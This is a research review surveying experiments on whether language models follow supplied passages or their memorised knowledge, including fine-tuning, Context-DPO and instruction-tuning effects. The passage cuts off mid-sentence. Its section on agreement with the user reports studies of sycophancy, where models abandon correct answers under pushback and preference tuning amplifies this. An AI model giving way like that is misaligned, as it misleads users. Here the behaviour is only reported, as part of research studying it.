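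Li and colleagues first found that larger models ignored counterfactual passages more often, both before fine-tuning and after ordinary fine-tuning, which supports the view that larger models rely more on memory. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of passages. If a passage answered the question, the model had to give that answer, even when it was false. If the passage was irrelevant, the model had to give the answer it had produced from memory before fine-tuning. The irrelevant passages matter because a model could do perfectly on the counterfactual ones by copying from every passage, relevant or not, and Kukreja and colleagues found that larger models are more prone to copy even random words.

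After this training, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model followed counterfactual passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Since the rate can't exceed 100%, the ordinarily fine-tuned version must have followed at most about 4% of them. The training also made the model six times better at ignoring irrelevant passages. Evidently the largest model could use the passage all along, and ordinary fine-tuning had trained it not to.

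Much of the change came from removing bad examples, as it did in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues compared four training sets that contained no counterfactual passages at all:

| Training set | Largest T5 followed the passage | PaLM 62B followed the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always required, even from irrelevant passages | 37% | 15% |
| Passage treated as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 51% | 20% |
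| Passage treated as relevant only after stricter checks | 54% | 33% |
| Stricter checks, and no TriviaQA, the noisiest source | 69% | 52% |

PaLM, the larger of the two, followed the passage less often than T5 in every row. As the training data became more reliable, PaLM's rate rose from two fifths of T5's to three quarters of it, so better training reduced the larger model's disadvantage but didn't turn it into an advantage. The two families differ in design as well as size, so the gap isn't purely an effect of scale.

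### Giving both answers

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. When tested on an altered passage that named the actor Freddie Highmore as the first human on the moon, the model answered "Freddie Highmore" from the passage and "Neil Armstrong" from memory.

The study used two model sizes and several kinds of training. The table shows how often each model's answer exactly matched the passage's answer when the passage was counterfactual.

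| Fine-tuning data | 770M | 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages, one answer | 67.8% | 66.8% |
| With counterfactual passages, one answer | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| With counterfactual passages, two answers | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| With empty and unrelated passages, two answers | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| With all of these, two answers | 81.0% | 84.9% |

In Longpre and colleagues' study, larger T5 models relied much more on memory after fine-tuning on imperfect search results. Neeman and colleagues used passages that annotators had judged to contain the answer, and the two model sizes differed by only one point (first row). Reliance on memory may therefore rise with size only when the training passages are unreliable. The comparison isn't exact, because Neeman and colleagues did not use a known-fact filter. Without a passage, the larger model answered 27.7% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 10.3%,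 so most questions involved no conflict with a correct memory, and the larger model faced more real conflicts.

The smaller model scored higher in three of these five rows, although Neeman and colleagues write that the 11-billion-parameter models did better in all cases. With the full training mixture, the larger model led by 3.9 points on counterfactual passages and by 3.2 points on unaltered ones. These similar leads seem to reflect better reading in general more than a special ability to override memory.

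Size made a bigger difference to how well the models separated the supplied text from memory. After full training, the smaller model gave the same answer for both sources on 34.0% of counterfactual passages, compared with 18.5% for the larger model. The larger model also gave the correct answer from memory for 44.7% of these passages, twice the smaller model's 22.3%. But it had learned some of these answers during fine-tuning. On questions whose answers hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning data, its figure was 12.7%.

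### What a model can do and what it does by default

These experiments measure a model's ability to follow supplied text when examples, instructions or training have made clear that it should. Many experiments with counterfactual passages instead measure its default tendency, because the prompt contains a passage and a question but doesn't specify whether to answer from the passage or memory.

Flipped labels are a favourable test of whether a model follows supplied text. The model can follow them without treating anything false as true, since "positive" could just be the prompt's label for a bad review. The prompt also repeats the rule up to 32 times. A false sentence about a film's director, by contrast, is a claim about the world that usually appears only once, and a model may have good reason to reject it.

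The number of examples alone makes a large difference. In Krishna Kumar's test, one flipped label had almost no effect on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which labelled 90.1% of short reviews correctly after one flipped example and 90.2% after one correct example. But a single false sentence can have a very large effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models on 450 questions about people and works. When a false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" came before the question, with no instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. Success with flipped labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model treats a passage.

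The two measures can also give different trends within one family. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) put statements of belief in the prompt and measured how often models followed them. The rate tended to fall with size in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 but mostly stayed high at every size in the tuned Qwen3 models. The smallest tuned Gemma model followed the statements in almost every case, but after eight examples with flipped labels it still labelled two thirds of short reviews by their ordinary meaning instead of following the flipped rule.

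A larger model can rely more on memory by default and still be better at following the text once the prompt or its training makes the task clear. This removes much of the apparent contradiction between the two views of size. Li and colleagues found something close to this in a single model, the largest PaLM. Similarly, one solved example raised the same model above chance on Memo Trap.

Clear instructions aren't always enough to get larger models to follow supplied text. Memo Trap and Redefine both state what the model should do, yet larger models often did worse on them when they weren't given a solved example. The 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM kept to the usual meanings of labels even after seeing 32 examples with flipped labels.

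Large models don't always favour memory by default. Jeripity Venkata asked every model all 450 questions, including obscure ones it may not have known, but even on the third with the most widely read subjects, four of his five models followed the false sentence they were given at least 94% of the time. Luo and colleagues found more resistance using harder academic questions and longer documents. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Across their test sets, the models resisted openly counterfactual claims most easily. The defaults of current models evidently depend heavily on the question and the text. These differences can't be attributed to scale because the sizes of GPT, Claude and Gemini haven't been published.

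The same models behaved very differently from their defaults when instructed which source to use. When told to use only the document, the five models Jeripity Venkata tested followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Some models were therefore worse at ignoring the text when asked to than at following it.

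## The case that instruction and preference tuning make models defer to supplied text

Current models may tend to follow false sentences in a prompt because their developers trained them to use whatever the prompt contains. Pretraining does not specifically train a base model to treat a passage as the source for its next answer. Instruction tuning adds examples in which a person asks for a summary, a translation or an answer based on a passage, and the correct response draws on that passage. A model does well on these examples by using the passage, even when it could have answered from memory.

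Preference tuning should then strengthen the habit of deferring to supplied text. A rater comparing two summaries can check both against the source and will usually prefer the one that fits it. People who include a passage in a prompt are normally asking for an answer based on it, so a model rewarded for doing what they ask should follow text that contradicts its memory more often than its base model does.

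But raters also care about truth. If a passage names Taiwan as the country the US fought in World War I, a rater who knows some history may prefer the response "Germany". Such preference data would reward answering from memory when the rater notices that the text is false and following the text when the rater doesn't, so the net effect depends on the data.

### Invented details in InstructGPT

The early evidence comes from InstructGPT, the GPT-3 models that OpenAI tuned on instructions and then on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering from a passage, where the output should contain only information from the input. They counted added information as a hallucination. GPT-3 hallucinated in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

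The tuned models clearly kept closer to the supplied text, but the inputs were ordinary customer prompts, not ones altered to contradict the models' memory. A model can stop adding details to a summary and still reject a false passage. The result also doesn't show that preference tuning was responsible, since InstructGPT had supervised tuning first. In the same paper's breakdown by training stage, the model with supervised tuning alone hallucinated less than the models that also had RLHF.

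### Agreement with the user

A second line of evidence concerns what raters reward. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people and the preference models trained on their judgements often prefer well-written sycophantic responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Shapira and colleagues that a reward model can turn such judgements into a general rule that agreement is good. If that rule also applied to agreement with supplied documents, preference tuning would make models defer to them too.

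Agreement with a user is only indirect evidence that tuning makes models defer to supplied text. A user who objects to an answer often supplies no competing fact, as in one of Blank and colleagues' prompts: "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". A model that gives way is then responding to pressure, whereas a passage offers a specific alternative without pressure. Many sycophancy tests also concern opinions on politics or philosophy, where the model has no memorized fact to give up. Deferring to the user can also conflict with deferring to the text, as when a user insists that a correct document is wrong.

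Even different kinds of agreement track each other poorly across training stages. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families with a checkpoint released after each stage. In the pushback test, they counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. In the opinion test, they counted how often it took the side that matched the user's stated beliefs.

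| Test | Model | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

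Supervised tuning made all three models more likely to share the user's opinion and less likely to abandon a correct answer. A single tendency to agree can't explain both changes, so it would be risky to infer how models treat documents from either one. Across these two tests and a third on personal advice, preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3.

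Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. On multiple-choice questions that it had first answered correctly, it gave way to an objection 12% of the time after supervised tuning and 32% after DPO. The difference between the studies is probably due to their tests. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated through four levels, the last of which included citations, and the model already gave way to these 60.5% of the time before DPO. In both studies, preference tuning slightly reduced Tülu 3's tendency to give way.

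DPO appears to have caused the increase in OLMo 3 by transferring a difference between two other models through responses that look neutral. Half of the preference data paired a chosen response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected response from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gave way to users 22.5 times as often. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the preference data in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them rewarded a model for abandoning a correct answer, so the increase did not come from examples of giving way. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the Qwen half of the data, the trained model's rate of giving way fell to 0.6%.

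The same process could unintentionally change how a model treats documents. If the model that writes the chosen responses follows passages that contradict its memory more often than the model that writes the rejected ones, DPO might make the trained model follow such passages more often too, and it might have the opposite effect if the first model follows them less often. Blank and colleagues did not test this, and the effect of model size on context-following is too uncertain to predict the direction of any change.

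Some deference also appears before the instruction-tuning and preference-tuning stages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that one measure of yielding in OLMo 3 7B rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. A comparison that starts from the finished base model would not include that rise.

### Training a model to prefer the passage

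Ordinary preference data don't make clear whether a model should follow a supplied document or its memory, but developers can write examples that favor the document. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) created ConFiQA, a set of questions with counterfactual passages, and used it in *Context-DPO* to train models to prefer the passage's answer to the memorized one.

The researchers began with facts about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages, which models should know well. They had GPT-4 write a description containing each fact, then replaced the key name with another of the same type. Some questions depend on a single fact. Others depend on a chain of two to four facts, of which either one or all are altered. In one example, the model has to name the head of state of the English footballer Bobby Moore's country, given passages in which Moore is American and Željko Komšić is the US president.

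Each question comes with two responses. The faithful response reasons from the passages to Komšić, and the "stubborn" response reasons from real facts to Charles III. DPO treats the faithful response as chosen and the stubborn one as rejected. For each pair, it minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

The input x contains the passages and question, y_w is the faithful response and y_l is the stubborn one. The model being trained gives a response probability π, and a frozen copy made before training gives it probability π_ref. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a change in probability counts.

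Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes the faithful response four times as likely as before and the stubborn response a quarter as likely. The difference in brackets is then log 16, or 2.77, and multiplying by β gives 1.39. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Training can lower the loss by raising the probability of the faithful response, lowering that of the stubborn one, or both. Supervised training on the faithful response alone has no term that directly lowers the probability of the stubborn one.

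Bi and colleagues scored a response as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer without negating it or also giving the original answer. For questions that depend on one fact, the rates were:

| Model | Before | Specially worded prompt | Supervised training on faithful responses | Context-DPO | Memorization ratio, before and after Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 0.294 to 0.035 |
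| Llama3-8B-instruct | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 0.553 to 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 0.508 to 0.123 |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 0.654 to 0.135 |

Bi and colleagues report average relative gains across the three versions of ConFiQA, from 35% for Llama2 to 280% for Qwen2. The 78% they give for Llama3 doesn't match their own results, which imply about 99%. Relative gains also look larger for models that started low. In percentage points, the gains in their table run from 31 for Llama2 to 50 for Qwen2. After training, the four models still followed chains in which every fact was false only 47% to 55% of the time.

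The training carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where the trained models gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time, up from 51% to 61%. Their scores barely changed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that they answered without a passage. So the models seem to have learned when to use the passage without losing much of what they knew.

The first column of the table counts against the general argument. All of these models had ordinary tuning, yet three of them followed fewer than 40% of the passages. GPT-4o followed only 12.1% and gave the memorized answer 56.7% of the time, and the rest of its responses counted as neither. Ordinary tuning evidently didn't make these models defer to whatever text they were given. But without scores for their base models, we can't tell from these figures whether tuning raised or lowered the rate.

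### An independent test of Context-DPO

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, repeated the training on five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They applied the known-fact filter and measured the *update rate* (one minus the memorization ratio). On ConFiQA questions, DPO raised the update rate to at least 0.94 in every model, from starting values between 0.36 and 0.59.

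The gain was much smaller on CounterFact, a separate set of false statements, where Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.558 to 0.646. Supervised training on a mixture made up mostly of conflicts raised the same model to 0.620, so DPO's advantage was modest on data unlike what it was trained on. The two methods also used different examples and amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Much of the gain on ConFiQA probably came from learning what its passages and answers look like.

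This also qualifies Bi and colleagues' conclusion that supervised training is insufficient. Their supervised training barely changed the models' behavior, but supervised training on other data did change it here, and it had a very large effect on PaLM in Li and colleagues' experiments. The choice of examples may matter as much as whether the training includes rejected responses.

Gupta and Gupta also found that DPO can lower scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several true passages. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 0.566 to 0.536 and Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 0.095, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's was unchanged. They warn that their automatic scoring, which searches each response for the two answers, agreed only moderately with a judge model. Under the judge model's scoring, the share of ConFiQA responses that followed the passage still rose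 from 46% to 70%. This context-following rate is not directly comparable with the update rate.

To see what DPO had changed, the researchers averaged the 1.5-billion-parameter model's internal activations before DPO on questions where it followed the passage, then subtracted the average for questions where it followed memory. Adding this difference to the same model's activations as it answered 137 questions raised its rate of passage answers from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO-trained model reached 75.9% on the same questions, and subtracting the difference from its activations removed most of its gain. DPO therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. Because the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the experiment doesn't show whether the tendency came from pretraining or from that earlier tuning.

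### Faithfulness against open-ended instructions

Following documents and following instructions appear to be different skills, since training a model on one can make it worse at the other. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on tasks that depend on supplied text: extracting answers from passages, answering in full sentences and summarizing news. The model became more faithful to its sources, but its score for following open-ended instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell by 37.9%.

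The score fell partly because responses got shorter. On a separate sample of instructions, it dropped by 36.8% overall but by only 22.0% among responses that stayed about the same length. Faithfulness rose partly for the trivial reason that Vicuna was unfamiliar with the prompt format before this training.

Wu and colleagues then reversed the order, training the base LLaMA-7B first on the text-dependent tasks and then on instruction data. Its instruction score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness on these tasks meant that the source supported each sentence of the response, as judged by a model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. Faithfulness fell more in longer responses, but it also fell considerably in shorter ones. It fell only slightly when the model just had to copy an answer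 from a passage.

This is a serious objection to the idea that instruction tuning automatically teaches deference, but the experiment was an extreme case. Wu and colleagues removed the instruction examples that came with a supplied text, so the second round of training never rewarded the model for using one. Real tuning data usually include such examples. The passages were also unaltered, so a lower score means that the model added unsupported material, not that it chose memory over a passage that contradicted it.

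The conflict between instruction following and faithfulness also depends on the training data. Training on a simple mixture of both kinds of task worked better than training on one and then the other. Wu and colleagues got better results than the mixture by having the model write several responses to each prompt, scoring them for both goals and training it further on the best. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over the simple mixture, while the instruction score held steady.

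### Does ordinary preference tuning have the same effect?

Context-DPO shows that preference tuning can make a model follow passages when the training data reward doing so. Finding out whether ordinary preference tuning has the same effect requires testing one model before and after that stage. This is possible with open releases such as *Tulu 3* (2024), which provides base, supervised, DPO and final checkpoints. The final checkpoints come after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

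*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) is the closest study. The researchers tested released checkpoints of OLMo 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and ran supervised tuning and DPO on Llama-3.2-1B themselves. Two of their three test sets used counterfactual passages. On both, the Llama model gave the passage's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout supervised tuning and DPO. Neither stage clearly raised this rate, but it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

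Wangsajaya and colleagues mainly asked which passages a model uses. After supervised tuning, the models more often followed passages that were short, fluent or similar in wording to the question. DPO largely undid these preferences in the small Llama model but strengthened the one for similar wording in the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this to differences between the chosen and rejected responses in the two models' preference data. Their explanation fits Blank and colleagues' finding that models trained with DPO can pick up incidental differences between responses. The explanation doesn't show whether the larger model followed passages more often overall.

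Other comparisons of training stages test whether models use information in a prompt when it doesn't contradict their memory. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the base OLMo-2-7B failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases. Supervised tuning reduced the failures to 58, and DPO then reduced them only to 49. Supervised tuning may therefore account for most of the improvement in using a prompt, at least in this model.

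*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that tuned models in three families followed one-sentence falsehoods less often than their base models did, with almost no difference for coherent passages. This counts against the case for deference, but comparing only the base and final models can't show which stage of tuning caused the difference.

Preference tuning can make a model worse at doing what a prompt asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side. The models complied less often as training went on, whether with supervised tuning, DPO or RLHF. In most failures, the model also couldn't recognize which answer matched the requested side. The questions were about values and the training rewarded only one side, so the result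 doesn't predict how a model will treat a false passage.

No published comparison yet isolates the effect of ordinary preference tuning on context-following. A suitable experiment would start from one supervised checkpoint, such as Tülu 3's, and train two copies for equally long on the same prompts, one with DPO on the chosen and rejected responses and the other with supervised training on the chosen responses alone. Blank and colleagues used this kind of control for sycophancy and found that supervised training increased it less than half as much as DPO did.

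The experimenters would then give the starting checkpoint and both copies the same counterfactual passages, using only questions that all three answer correctly from memory. They would need to report context, memory and other answers separately, and to test prompts with and without an instruction about which source to use. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a difference was larger than expected by chance. Saving checkpoints during tuning would also help, because reliance on the passage can rise early and fall later. If the DPO copy followed the passages more often than the supervised copy, the extra deference would have come from learning to prefer one response over another rather than from more training on good responses.

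## The case that instruction tuning moves models back toward memory

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning and found that their reliance on supplied text first rose and then fell. They argue that ordinary instruction data contains many examples that include a passage but that a model can answer from memory, and that training on these examples gradually shifts the model back towards memory. Comparing a model only before and after tuning can miss this rise and fall, and could show an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on when training stops.

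### The rise and fall during tuning

Goyal and colleagues tuned three base models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, for up to two epochs (passes through the data). They used three public instruction datasets: Alpaca, UltraChat and TULU, which is older than the mixture behind Tülu 3. They tested the models on three kinds of conflict every 50 training steps.

The first set has biographies of 500 real people, in which a program has swapped the names. In one, Enrico Fermi is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the Mona Lisa. The second has 400 questions about world facts, with false passages written by ChatGPT. Goyal and colleagues varied where the answer appeared in these passages, because in an earlier generated set the answer usually came near the beginning, which made the test easy. The third is Memo Trap, where the model has to end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

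They counted a response as a context answer if it contained the passage's answer and as a memory answer if it contained the true one, so a response that mentioned both would count as both. They don't describe filtering for facts the models already knew, but many of the questions are about very famous facts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

When Llama2-7B was tuned on TULU, its average context-following rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. The rate on world facts rose from 40% to almost 90% before gradually declining, and the rate on altered quotations rose from 40% to 70% before falling. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of them was SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers, so the model was not simply getting worse at reading.

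The pattern also appeared with the other base models and datasets. It persisted when the prompt included an instruction to answer "based on the input context only". Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but full fine-tuning of Llama2-7B gave the same result.

In the TULU run, the model followed the passages less often at the end of tuning than at its peak, but still slightly more often than before tuning, so the result doesn't show that tuning left it more reliant on memory than its base model. The low starting point may also be misleading, since the base model wasn't trained on the prompt format, and some of the early rise could come from learning to answer in that format.

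Some of the passages are also ambiguous. In one, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. A model that names Kabul as the capital counts as relying on memory, but it could be answering about the present day.

### Explanations that the experiments ruled out

Overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline. Llama2-7B's context-following on the quotations peaked well before the end of the first epoch, before the model had trained on any example twice. Ordinary forgetting, in which a model steadily loses skills that its new training data doesn't exercise, doesn't explain the decline either, because context-following improved at first.

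Goyal and colleagues tested whether the decline in context-following came from models memorizing facts in the tuning data that contradicted the test passages. Their test used passages that gave false capitals, suggesting for example that the capital of France is Lyon. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention a country or its capital and tuned Llama2-7B again, but context-following on the capitals test still rose and then fell. The model had become more inclined to answer from memory in general, including on facts that the tuning data never mentioned.

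A shortage of passages in the data does not seem to explain the rise and fall. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a separate input text, and the rest ask for facts or writing without one, but tuning on that 30% alone still produced a rise and fall. So did tuning on SQuAD, where each passage contains the answer word for word.

### Examples that memory can answer

These failures led Goyal and colleagues to divide the examples by whether the model needs the passage. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument she played, nobody could answer without the passage, so the example is *context-critical*. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, a model that knows he played the violin can answer correctly without the passage. Goyal and colleagues call such examples *non-context-critical*, but "memory-answerable" describes most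 of them more directly.

A passage can also become unnecessary partway through a response. During tuning, the model predicts each token of the correct response given all the earlier correct tokens. If an instruction asks for the top five scorers from a given country, the model needs the country's name to predict the first player. When it predicts the other four, the first player's name already indicates the country.

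To measure how much an example depends on its passage, they removed the passage and computed the *perplexity* of the correct response, which is high when the model predicts the response poorly. They then discarded the quarter of Alpaca with the lowest perplexity, the examples the model predicted best without the passage. When they tuned Llama2-7B on the rest, context-following on world facts rose and then barely fell. After the same filtering of SQuAD, context-following on the capitals test did not fall.

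This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because changing the suspected cause nearly eliminates the effect. They don't report a comparison with a random quarter of the data removed, but a smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the result, since cutting Alpaca to the 30% with input texts did not prevent the fall. The filtered data did produce lower scores on the standard benchmarks than all of Alpaca.

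### How the gradient changes

Even if memory-answerable examples favour memory, context-following rises at first because examples contribute different amounts to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss pushes up the correct answer's logit with a strength of 1 − p, which is near 1 for an example the model gets badly wrong and near 0 for one it has mastered.

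Early in training, the model assigns a low probability p to the correct answers for context-critical examples because it cannot answer them from memory. These examples therefore produce large gradients, which raise p by increasing attention to the passage. As p approaches 1, their gradients shrink, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the memory-answerable examples. If memory predicts the answers to those examples better than the passage does, the model can lower the loss by shifting attention back to the subject of the question, which triggers the memorized fact. When the passage and memory support different answers, this shift favours the memory answer.

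An illustration with invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose the model puts a share a of its attention on the context and the rest on the question's subject. The logit of the correct answer is

z = a · C + (1 − a) · M

where C is the support from the context and M is the support from memory. Suppose also that the competing answers have a fixed total weight of 20, so p = e^z / (e^z + 20). The push on the model's attention is then proportional to

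(1 − p) · (C − M)

A positive value moves attention towards the context and a negative value towards memory. Suppose a context-critical example has C = 8 and M = 0, and a memory-answerable one has C = 3 and M = 5.

| Attention on context | Context-critical example: p | Push | Memory-answerable example: p | Push | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | +6.4 | 0.83 | −0.3 | +6.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | +0.1 | 0.55 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

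When the model puts little attention on the context, the context-critical example has about 19 times the push of the memory-answerable one. When the model puts most of its attention there, the memory-answerable example has nearly eight times the push of the context-critical one, partly because the model now makes too little use of the memory that would help with that example.

The two pushes balance when a is about 0.67. With small training steps and fixed values of C and M, attention would rise to that point and stay there. It would rise and then fall only if a training step overshot that point or the point moved during training, for example because the model memorized more of the facts in its tuning data.

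### The one-layer theory

Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is three tokens that stand for the context, the subject and the relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". During tuning, the correct answer is always the context token.

The proof needs several simplifying assumptions:

- Training changes only the weights that determine attention. The weights that store facts stay fixed.
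- The model starts with equal attention on the context and the subject, and none on the relation.
- Each subject has one answer, and each pair of subject and answer appears only once in the data.
- All subjects share one direction in the model's internal representation, and all contexts share another, so learning from one example affects attention in the others.
- In the memory-answerable examples, the subject initially predicts the answer better than the context does.
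- There are at least as many context-critical examples as memory-answerable ones.

Under these conditions and for a suitable learning rate, the first update moves attention towards contexts in general, and the gradient for the second update points back towards subjects. Goyal and colleagues then compare the probabilities of the two competing answers when context and memory conflict. The context answer's share of their combined probability rises with the first update and falls with the second.

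The "suitable learning rate" in the proof is large enough for the first update to put almost all attention on the context in the context-critical examples. Further changes in attention then hardly affect those examples, so the memory-answerable ones determine the second update. The proof therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but not that it happens at ordinary learning rates. It also covers only two updates, whereas the real models changed over hundreds.

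Two further results cover conditions closer to real tuning. Adding questions that have no passage, and whose answers the model has already memorized, increases the push towards subjects. If training can also change the weights that store facts, the model starts to memorize the answers to the context-critical examples. It can then answer those examples from memory, which would shift the balance in the illustration towards memory as training continues.

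In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this, because in a model with many layers, information from the context spreads to other positions, and attention to the context's own tokens no longer shows how much the model uses the context.

### Attempts to prevent the fall

Removing the examples that the model could answer from memory worked well on Alpaca and SQuAD, but it requires data in which the passage is separate from the instruction. Many collections mix the two, so Goyal and colleagues tried two other methods.

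The first remedy was to add passages with swapped answers, as Longpre and colleagues had done. Training on passages that contradict memory penalizes the model for relying on it, which should offset the push from examples the model can answer from memory. When the added passages amounted to 10% of Alpaca's size, context-following improved notably on the false biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on the altered quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that training on false passages discourages answers that agree with known facts, as SQuAD's correct answers do. With TULU, the added passages made up only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy hardly changed, but the biographies improved very little and context-following kept declining.

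The second method was to train only the weights that determine attention, so that the model could store fewer new facts. This improved context-following on world facts but not on the biographies or quotations, and could lower scores on the standard benchmarks.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) later took up the first method. It accepts Goyal and colleagues' explanation and adds ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues' set of counterfactual passages, to its training data. The narrow benefit on biographies is a reason for caution, and so is Gupta and Gupta's finding that DPO on ConFiQA helped much less on another set of false statements.

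Changing the mixture of data may be more effective than adding a few false passages. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues compared models tuned with and without supplied texts. The models tuned with supplied texts followed the text in their prompts more closely and relied less on memory. Goyal and colleagues agree that the composition of the data matters, but their experiments show that supplying a text with every example isn't enough if the model already knows the answers.

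### Chat templates and planted sentences

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, reached a similar explanation using a different kind of test. They placed one sentence, about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They scored each response by the share of the sentence's keywords it contained, then averaged the scores over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position.

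They compared the base and official instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They also tested each tuned model with and without its *chat template*, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Most of the tuned models recalled less than their base versions with the template, but recall recovered without it, sometimes to above the base model's level.

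Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The difference was only 0.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version. The largest gap was in another model, which recalled 84.7% with the template and 99.3% without it. However, tuning did not always reduce recall. One base model recalled only 86.9%, while its tuned version recalled 95.6% with the template and 98.2% without it.

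So tuning had not destroyed the ability to find information in the prompt. The template seems to trigger a habit learned in tuning, where the same markers surround every example. Wang and colleagues looked for this habit in one attention head in a middle layer, the one that attended most to the user's text. In every model, applying the template reduced that head's attention to the user's tokens and increased its attention to the assistant's.

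They then artificially raised attention to the user's text in the two Llama-2 chat models. Recall in the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of what it had lost with the template. This is some evidence that reduced attention causes part of the loss, but they chose the best setting on the same test, which probably inflates the gain. Scores fell slightly on DROP, where the model has to count or calculate with facts from a passage. Some models, including Llama 3, showed the drop in attention but still recalled the planted sentence perfectly in texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

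The planted sentence doesn't contradict anything in the model's memory, so this test measures retrieval from the prompt, not whether the model follows the prompt or its memory when the two conflict. A model could find the sentence every time and still answer "Paris" when the prompt names another city as the capital of France. The results are relevant to conflicts only because a model that gives less attention to the user's text may also rely less on that text when it contradicts memory.

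### Marking the examples that need the context

Wang and colleagues suspected that models learn the habit from instruction data in which the response barely depends on what the user supplied. Goyal and colleagues had found such examples by removing the passage and measuring perplexity. Wang and colleagues instead used attention, which requires no separate passage. For each response in the data, they computed

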